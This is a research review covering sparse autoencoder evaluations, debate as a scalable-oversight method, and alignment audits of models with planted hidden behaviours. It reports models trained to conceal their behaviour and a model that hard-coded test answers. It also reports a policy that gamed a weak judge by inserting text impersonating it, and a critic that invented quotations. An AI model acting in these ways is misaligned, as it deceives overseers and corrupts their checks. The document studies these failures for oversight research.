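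Checking SAEs against known facts can also reveal differences that the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction error miss. SAEs with 8,192 features scored no better on those measures than SAEs with 4,096, but they captured more facts about the board. Karvonen and colleagues chose these facts themselves, so the objection about human-chosen attributes applies here too, but it is weaker because the probes show that the model represents these facts almost perfectly.

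### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers can avoid the objection by generating artificial activations from features they have defined themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong features, even when the right ones are known to exist.

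The same paper also uses the low baseline that Makelov and colleagues used. On real language models, SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned anything in training.

Synthetic data is only as realistic as the assumptions behind it. To be more realistic than simpler versions, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates thousands of features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies, as features in language models probably do. It reproduces several problems known from real models, including sparse autoencoders that reconstruct the data well without learning good features.

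### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. A linear probe on the model's activations did this almost perfectly. A probe limited to one SAE feature did not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fitted them well but did noticeably worse on new kinds of request.

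These results mainly support the explanation that SAE training fails to find the right features. The ordinary probe succeeded, so the model does represent harmful intent in a usable form. Poor feature selection is unlikely to explain the failure, because the team used labels to choose the features. They also trained a probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which avoids the selection problem by letting the probe use everything the SAE kept. This probe still did worse on new kinds of request than the probe on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded something relevant.

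Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap, so some of this loss was an ordinary engineering problem. The team still made basic SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs as one tool among several. The team's comparison covers a concept that people already know how to label. A large part of the case for SAEs is finding concepts that nobody has thought of, and a probe can't look for those.

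### The AxBench scores

The evidence that researchers choose the wrong features comes mainly from steering. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, asks a model to follow ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it towards an unrelated concept. A language model acting as judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

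score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0. In an example from a later study, a model steered with an "alcohol" feature correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. The response got full marks for the concept and the instruction but 1 for fluency, so its score was 1.5.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that SAEs had done badly on AxBench because of the features tested. They ran their own version on the same model, the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-9B, and compared the results with AxBench's published scores.

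| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, features selected with labels | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strong features only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting instructs the model to include the concept, and LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights on texts that contain it. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, which is close to Makelov's method for making labelled features. This kind of averaging did well at swapping names in a fixed sentence, but here it scores below the best SAE features, so a labelled average does not set an upper limit on how well open-ended steering can work.

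### Features that detect and features that act

Arad and colleagues explain the poor scores by distinguishing features that respond to words in the input from features that change the output. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, which shows only what it responds to. One feature activated on the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified it, the model repeated the word "school", as though "primary" had just appeared, rather than writing about anything primary.

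To find features that change the output, they list the 20 words that a feature's direction most favours in the model's vocabulary. They then turn the feature up strongly after a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and compute

P = (1 − r/V) p

where p is the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 words, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The feature's *output score* is the increase in P. The "primary" feature scored close to zero. A feature for hair scored 0.81, and at a suitable strength it led the model to write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

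In a separate test on randomly chosen features, keeping only those with high output scores roughly doubled how often the model used the words each feature promotes. Removing the same number at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, because the output score also measures how strongly a feature promotes those words. The AxBench scores are better evidence, since a judge decides whether the concept is present.

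### Why the unfiltered scores were already higher

In Arad and colleagues' own set-up, filtering out features raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (a factor of 1.2). The total improvement is roughly threefold, from starting scores of 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31, but about 29% of the rise at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31 had occurred before they removed any features.

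They suggest two reasons for the higher starting point. AxBench did not release its sample of instructions, so they had to draw a new one, and scores from a language-model judge may be unstable. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, whereas AxBench used a version of GPT-4o.

The order of averaging may matter too. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages these scores. Arad and colleagues first average each of the three ratings over five answers, then take the harmonic mean. Averaging the ratings first never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. Suppose one fluent answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but omits the concept. Each scores 0, so AxBench's average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction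 and 2 for fluency, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. Steered models often trade the concept against the instruction in this way, so the effect could be substantial.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random SAE features, using AxBench's order of averaging and a GPT-4o judge. They drew their own instructions, but their results were still largely consistent with AxBench's low scores. The new instructions are therefore a less likely explanation than the judge or the averaging, although Jørgensen and Hansen tested different layers. Arad and colleagues did not rerun LoRA or prompting under their own conditions, so their score of 0.546 is not strictly comparable with LoRA's 0.602.

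### What happens to the concepts

Filtering also removes concepts from the average. AxBench pairs each concept with one SAE feature, so when Arad and colleagues drop a weak feature, they drop its concept too. If 40 of 100 concepts have features that score 0.6 and the other 60 have features that score 0.1, the average is 0.3. Dropping the 60 weak features doubles the average to 0.6, even though no concept's score has improved.

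Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remained, but their averages put an upper limit on the share. No concept can score below zero, so if the two averages come from the same runs, at most 54% of concepts (0.293/0.546) remained at layer 20 and at most 82% at layer 31. The published scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts, including those for which the SAE had only a weak feature.

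The filtered scores therefore show that some SAE features steer well and that researchers can find them with little compute, but not that an SAE has a good feature for whatever concept a user wants. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to score LoRA and prompting on only the concepts left after filtering, or count each dropped concept as a failure for the SAE.

### Choosing features with labels

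Jørgensen and Hansen used human labels to choose SAE features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and every tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They ignored rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches.

With tags from several of the forums, steering came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA but stayed below prompting. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so features that detected a topic well usually also produced it. This seems to conflict with the "primary" example. Detecting a topic across a whole post may require a different kind of feature from detecting one word.

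The concepts also changed, as the tags are simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting scored higher with them too. Keeping the best 50 pairs selects topics that the SAE happens to represent well, along with the features that represent them. When AxBench used labels to select features, it had to find one for every concept it was given, and its scores were no better overall (0.186 and 0.143 with labels, 0.191 and 0.140 without). The labels could only help choose features by when they are active, so AxBench could still have missed features that affect the output.

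The judge may also have scored the SAEs too low. One feature labelled "training" led the model to draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the judge gave this output 0 for the concept. But Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with SAEs, so how well the approach works may depend on the model or the SAEs. They describe steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, and think it is more useful for research than for products.

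Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 SAEs on three models. How interpretable an SAE's features were correlated only weakly with how well it steered (rank correlation 0.298). Of two SAEs, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. They then chose features by how much they changed the model's confidence about the next word. This improved steering by about 53% over selection by output score, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared. They tested several groups of features and kept the best group for each SAE, which may have inflated the gain.

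An ideal selector would show how much of the steering gap comes from choosing the wrong features. Researchers would fix a list of concepts in advance, search the whole SAE for the feature that steers best towards each one, and weight every concept equally. A score close to LoRA's would mean that selection had been the main problem, while a low score would mean that the SAE lacked the right features. Neither Arad and colleagues nor Jørgensen and Hansen ran this test. Computing an output score takes about six seconds per feature, so one GPU could screen an SAE with 16,000 features in a little over a day.

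## Debate with stronger arguers and better-informed judges

*Debate* is one proposal for getting reliable judgements on tasks that people can't judge alone and for which nobody has true labels. Two models argue about an answer, and a less capable judge decides which of them wins. Each model is trained to win, in the hope that the best way to win is to tell the truth.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method with an example in which two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because the models raise the passport problem themselves, the judge only has to follow their exchange about it.

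A debate has four replaceable parts: the arguers, the judge, the evidence each of them can see, and the training meant to find good strategies. The method's central claim, which is separate from these parts, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" (Irving and colleagues). Debate may fail even if this claim is true, because the arguers are clumsy or the judge is careless, but if the claim is false, more skilful arguers will only make the lies more convincing.

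### Perfect arguers before a limited judge

Irving and colleagues state the ideal case as a theorem about computation. The judge is an algorithm H that can do only a modest amount of work. Working alone, H can answer only the questions it can compute quickly. In a debate about a question q, the first arguer can win if

∃x<sub>0</sub> ∀x<sub>1</sub> ∃x<sub>2</sub> … H(q, x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1

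This means that it has an opening statement x<sub>0</sub> such that, whatever the reply x<sub>1</sub>, it has a further statement x<sub>2</sub>, and so on, until H decides in its favour. With enough rounds and perfect play, such debates can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of those are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

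The theorem assumes that both arguers have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge decides the final small question correctly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since no real model will be able to solve every problem in PSPACE. A later theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), counts the bits of a debate that a judge has to inspect and concludes that very few can be enough.

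Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with nearly ideal arguers. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two players who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change its story | Debate, liar names its digit first |
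|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The players chose each pixel with a search that tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score them. The random pixels therefore show how the judge does when the arguers have no skill, and the debates show how it does when their skill is nearly the best possible. The rules of the debate mattered as much as the arguers' skill. With four pixels, making the liar commit to one digit accounts for 25.5 of the 37 points gained over random pixels.

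The players could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show, because every pixel they revealed was genuine. In a verbal debate, players can also make false statements.

### People in place of models

Language models in 2018 could not hold a serious argument, so researchers used people instead, as Parikh and Zitnick had done for parts of a vision system. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates, many about physics problems, in which people served as both arguers and judges.

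The dishonest arguers found many ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. When arguers were evasive, the new rules made them state explicit claims and pick one to pursue. When they used ambiguous words and later chose the most convenient meaning, a new rule allowed opponents to question a copy of the arguer that had not seen where the debate went. (This rule suits models better than people.)

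Another problem was that the scoring rewarded overconfidence. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest arguer says 98% while the dishonest one claims 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest arguer wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins and losses with a score that heavily penalises overconfidence.

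The researchers could not fix one last problem, which they call *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest arguer can build a long argument that contains a fatal mistake, without either side knowing where it is.

### A mistake that neither side can find

Bob wins the debate about primes only because he can tell which half contains the false count. Barnes and Christiano describe a case where he couldn't. RSA-2048 is a very large number known to be a product of smaller ones, although nobody has found them. A dishonest arguer claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this by saying that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest arguer knows that at least one of these statements is false, because a quick test shows that the number is not prime. But nobody knows enough about the factors to say which one is false.

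The judge might still side with the honest arguer here, because the proof that the quick test works is much easier to check than a search for factors. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge this, and think the physics debates are the more serious problem. In their recipe for the dishonest side, the arguer picks a substantial statement that is probably true if its answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the statement is true and supports the answer, then defends the statement in the same way. After many repetitions, the arguer is either defending something true or has a large stock of false statements to draw on.

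Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and a debate can examine ten. If neither side knows where the mistake is, the debate will find it about 1% of the time. The rest of the time, the judge sees ten correct steps and hears the honest arguer insist that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge would see almost the same thing if the argument were sound and its opponent were lying about the mistake.

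This counts against the format because arguing more skillfully would not help. The people in these debates knew that the conclusion was wrong and could say so clearly, but the rules required them to point to the error. The theorem still holds, because an arguer with unlimited computing power could always find the error. But nobody can build such an arguer, so the theorem's upper limit is a poor guide to what debate can achieve.

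Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate between arguers with limited computing power can establish little more than what the arguers could prove by writing out the whole argument for checking. An expert may be rightly confident of an answer because of long experience but be unable to write out such an argument for a layperson.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

One reply is to require the complete written argument, which gives up the main advantage of a short debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change what the second arguer has to do. The *prover* still divides a claim into smaller claims. The *estimator* no longer has to find the false one and only gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate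 moves to that smaller claim and repeats until a person can judge the claim directly. In the last round the prover receives

a(v − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if the prover called p too low and −1 if it called p too high. The estimator receives the opposite amount.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that a number has no factors and splits the range where the smallest factor could be into ten intervals. Neither the prover nor the estimator knows which interval contains it. The estimator gives "no factor here" a probability of 0.9 for each interval, and the prover picks one and says 0.9 is too low. If a judge could check that interval immediately, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero, so the estimator doesn't need to find the factor to avoid losing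 on average.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep the average reward of any dishonest prover low, using computing power comparable to the prover's, even if the argument is obfuscated. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. That factor is 64 for two claims but more than a billion for ten, so each step has to use only a few claims.

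The other guarantee is that an honest prover can win. This requires the prover to know the answers to its own smaller claims, and the argument to be *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be overturned to reverse the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps is less stable. If each step fails in a different 1% of cases, the conclusion fails in 10% of cases, so ρ = 10.

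An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> for an argument d levels deep. With five levels, that is about 1/4,000 for the drug argument and 1/1,000,000 for the fragile one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the method will reject some true claims because every workable argument for them is too fragile. They think this makes the method less useful but not less safe. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments in their debates were also often long and fragile, so the loss of usefulness could be large.

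Both guarantees also hold only if the judge is right about the last small claim. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition in a July 2026 revision.

The choice of goal for an ideal arguer also needs care. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a Responder that tries to minimise its worst-case losses. In the worst case it loses every round whatever it does, so every strategy, even a useless one, counts as optimal. The guarantees improve if the arguers instead minimise regret, or how much worse they did than they could have done.

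### Stories that the judge could not read

Most experiments on debate have had to create an arguer who knows more than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested showing the arguers something that the judge can't see, which uses extra information as a substitute for better reasoning.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions about long texts. People who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. People who had not read the whole text then chose between the answers, and the arguments did not help them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Readers again did about as well without arguments as with them.

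*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection and found the opposite. Judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right only half the time. When skilled people replaced a language model as arguers, debate improved and consultancy got worse. The central claim predicts this, since a skilled liar does more harm when nobody replies.

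Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied the arguers' skill on a larger scale in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used models as arguers and made them more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge model preferred. Judges were more accurate when the arguers were more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

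In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced human judges with language models weaker than the arguers. They also added mathematics, coding, logic and image questions, on which the judge could see the same problem as the arguers. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. But on questions with no hidden information, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

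| Experiment | Arguers | Judges | Could judges see the evidence? | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | People | Briefly | No |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People or a model | People | No | Yes, with skilled people arguing |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Models of varying persuasiveness | Models and people | No | Yes, and more with persuasive arguers |
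| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Strong models | Weaker models | On most tasks | More than consultancy, but not reliably more than answering alone |

### Whether the idealised parts explain the disagreement

Hiding the text from the judge idealises the arguers' expertise by making it easy to pass on. An arguer with the story can quote the sentence that settles the question, and the judge can immediately recognise its importance. An expert mathematician often has no such sentence to quote. Some of the benefit in the story experiments comes from passing on evidence rather than helping the judge reason, which probably explains much of the difference between the results on hidden stories and those on visible problems.

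It can't fully explain why the two earliest groups disagree, since both used human arguers who had read texts that their judges had not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists three differences that Michael and colleagues had pointed out. In the later experiment, the judges could not read any of the story, they could ask questions, and the debates continued until they were ready to decide. All three changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

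Debate can also look good against consultancy partly because consultants are randomly assigned an answer to defend, which makes consultancy look bad. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, mentions an AI judge that accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, such a judge is right 50% of the time (half of 90% plus half of 10%), which is no better than guessing. If the consultant could choose its own answer and chose correctly 70% of the time, the same judge would be right 66% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues trained a better-calibrated judge and additional consultants. Judges still became more accurate as debaters improved, and no other method showed a significant trend like this.

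Persuasive debaters remain a doubtful substitute for ideal ones. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes debaters whose prompts were evolved over 15 generations to win more often. The judge's accuracy rose along with their success, but the paper calls this only relatively weak evidence about what optimal debaters would do. The trend among current debaters may not continue once one learns to build obfuscated arguments.

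### When a critic helps

Newer experiments measure more directly what the arguers add. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge, who could see the whole problem, decided whether it was right. The consultant defended its own solution, so no model had to argue for an answer it would otherwise have rejected as false.

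They measured the judge's success with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic raised this score by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, although one of these gains shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairings showed no significant gain.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once the critic had spoken. In one of these, the judge's rate of checking fell from 67–82% of correct verdicts to 16–31%. Because the two conditions always occurred together, these five pairings can't show whether either alone would have been enough.

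Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not provide the same benefit as a critic. The judges therefore seem to have benefited from an independent check, but these results give little support to the idea that a long exchange helps judges find the truth.

Judges of different strengths may also need different formats. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two consultants work through their disagreement together. With the weakest judge, the method scored 6.3% higher than debate on average, but with two stronger judges it scored 3.7% and 2.8% lower.

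*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. The judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant did not help them. The debate result was a real improvement on their earlier beliefs, but guessing would have given 50%. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and guessing could easily produce 53. A weighted vote among several people improved more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the second change may be due to chance.

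### Training with a weak judge and with the right answers

A judge might do well on existing arguments and still be a bad source of reward, because training favours answers that exploit its weaknesses. A second team led by Kenton tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained one of Google's Gemini models with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, and earned reward as a critic whenever the judge rejected them.

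| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weak judge, reading only the solution | 72.6% |
| The weak judge, reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| An answer checker that knows the right answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly, having a critic kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. Without one, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Developers who have no right answers to check against can't tell when to stop training, so they need accuracy to hold up after its peak.

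The result depended on keeping the critic's statements short. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. When the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them, so lying was easier than refuting a lie, at least for that judge. Letting the model answer its critic brought accuracy nearly back to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique.

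In one of their smaller experiments, Kenton and colleagues used true labels to find out what was limiting the critic. They first trained a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. They then rewarded a critic for getting the weak judge to reach the true verdict, and it improved only slowly. An inability to recognise mistakes can't explain this slow improvement. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy, but they did not repeat the test with a better judge.

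### What an ideal judge would know

The answer checker in that experiment is one kind of ideal judge. Using it shows how far the model could improve with perfect rewards, but its verdict doesn't depend on what the arguers say, so anyone who had such a judge would not need a debate.

A more useful ideal is a judge who sees only what the real judge would see and reasons about it perfectly. After each possible debate t, this judge chooses the answer that is most likely to be right. Its accuracy is

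Σ max<sub>a</sub> P(a, t)

where P(a, t) is the probability that answer a is right and debate t takes place, and the sum runs over all possible debates. If this number is below the target, no judge could make the format work with those arguers. If it is above the target and the real judge falls short, the real judge is the problem.

Suppose the obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps is sound half the time and has one hidden mistake the other half, and the debate exposes the mistake in 1% of the flawed cases. An ideal judge rejects the argument when the mistake appears and accepts it otherwise. This judge is right about every sound argument and 1% of the flawed ones, or 50.5% overall. A judge who already knew the answer would score 100%, so the score would not reveal that the debate had failed.

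This definition works well for hidden stories, because no amount of reasoning will reveal a text that the judge has not read. It fails for mathematics, because a perfect reasoner could solve the problem from the question alone, and the ideal judge would again make the debate unnecessary. For such tasks, the definition also needs to limit how much work the judge can do, like the limit on H in the theorem. The ideal judge then makes no mistakes in the steps it has time for, but can't solve the problem without the arguers.

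Researchers can approximate an ideal judge by training one on many debates about questions whose answers they know, then testing it on new questions. Anthropic (2023) described a plan like this with a fixed group of debaters. Fixing the debaters makes the judge's score easier to interpret, but debaters trained against the new judge might find different weaknesses in it. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed because, if the judge and debaters learn together from the right answers, the experiment relies on the knowledge that debate is supposed to provide.

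The trained judge also has to answer the same questions without the debate. GPT-5.2 scored 90.4%, but it was already right 84.9% of the time before reading anything. If a judge model had memorised a story that was supposed to be hidden from it, this leakage would raise the ceiling in the same way.

Real judges probably leave some information unused. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people whose explanations for their verdicts relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, although the groups were small and some cases were harder than others. A trained judge could help explain why the 2022 debates didn't help readers. If it learned to pick the right answers from the same arguments, the readers had missed something useful in them. If it did no better than the readers, the problem would more likely be the arguments.

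## Audits of models whose hidden behaviour is known

An *alignment audit* examines a whole model, rather than one answer at a time as a debate judge does. It usually takes place before release and looks for behaviour that the developers did not intend or that the model conceals. The auditor, who may be a person or a language-model agent, talks to the model, uses whatever tools are available and reports any suspicions.

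When an audit finds nothing, either the model is harmless or the auditor missed something. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the truth is often unknown when misbehaviour arises naturally. Researchers therefore train models, called *model organisms*, to have a particular bad habit. Because they know the habit, they can check separately whether a tool's output pointed to it, whether the auditor noticed, and whether the final report named it.

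Early tests used only a few models with known hidden behaviour. An agent in Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an automated agent work together to audit five models. They identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones, but the three had not been trained to conceal the sabotage.

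### Fifty-six models and one investigator

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The 14 planted behaviours include inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The team trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to hide it. Half the models learned from conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and half from invented documents describing a model that had it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that without the concealment training, the conversation-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained models on about 51%. The stronger form of this training, KTO, uses earlier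 admissions as examples of what to avoid.

The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the audited model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. With 16 runs for each combination of audited model and configuration, the experiment has 11,648 audits.

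| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three techniques for getting unusual text out of the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same techniques, with a second model writing varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model while steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The gains from varied inputs came mostly from the document-trained models. The best tool, which has the model continue a piece of text, succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall success rate was 58.0% across four groups of equal size, so it must have averaged about 31% on the two conversation-trained groups. On the conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

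The 58.0% is a better baseline rather than an upper limit, because the second model did not know the planted behaviour either. It may be slightly too high, because the researchers developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, using the known answers to judge which versions worked.

### Evidence that does not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, they ran each tool on a fixed set of inputs, put all the output into a single prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked for ten guesses. In the other, a judge model that knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. A tool passed on a given model if the judge counted at least 10% of the tool's output as strong evidence.

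Tools that did well in these tests often failed to improve the investigator's results. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

Hindsight may explain part of the gap. A mention of regulation stands out to a judge who knows that the model is biased against AI regulation, but an auditor sees it among dozens of other topics. The judge had instructions to reject evidence that a busy auditor would overlook, which should reduce this problem. However, a judge who knows the answer can't easily tell what an auditor would overlook. The single-prompt test avoids the problem because the model making the guesses doesn't know the answer.

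### Three explanations for the gap

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that agents underuse good tools. Agents given the plain text-continuation tool never called it in two thirds of runs. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours in document-trained models that the version with varied inputs reliably revealed. When given a tool for choosing the opening words of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

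The investigator and the second model, which wrote the varied inputs, were both Claude Haiku 4.5, so the investigator could presumably have written similar inputs. But the second model had instructions on what kinds of input tend to work, and it produced 20 or 100 of them per call. Tool output was also excluded from the investigator's allowance, so this extra work probably didn't count towards it. The improvement could therefore come from more attempts, better attempts or a larger effective allowance. Requiring the investigator to use the plain tool just as often would help separate these explanations, but the team reports no such run.

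Another explanation is that noisy tools distract agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which most of the planted behaviours don't involve.

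| Planted behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Protecting animals by withholding information | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Petri's output clearly contained useful information, but agents who read it lost almost as many successes on the second behaviour as they gained on the first. Models steered towards honesty caused a different problem by confessing to faults they did not have. An auditor who could recognise bad evidence would ignore it and do about as well as with chat alone, so the fall from 35.5% to 22.3% is good evidence that the agents were distracted.

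The remaining explanation is that agents see relevant evidence but don't think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents asked general questions about coding and puzzles. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

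These are examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. In other cases the agent did make the connection. On one of the models biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 with chat alone, and in eight when it also had the sparse autoencoder's features.

The design of some tools also limits how many failures under-use can explain. The sparse autoencoder tool takes no settings and returns its findings on 50 prompts in a single call, so an agent can hardly use it badly except by never calling it. If the call doesn't help, the cause must be missing evidence, too much noise or the agent's failure to form the right hypothesis.

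### Handing the agent what it failed to find

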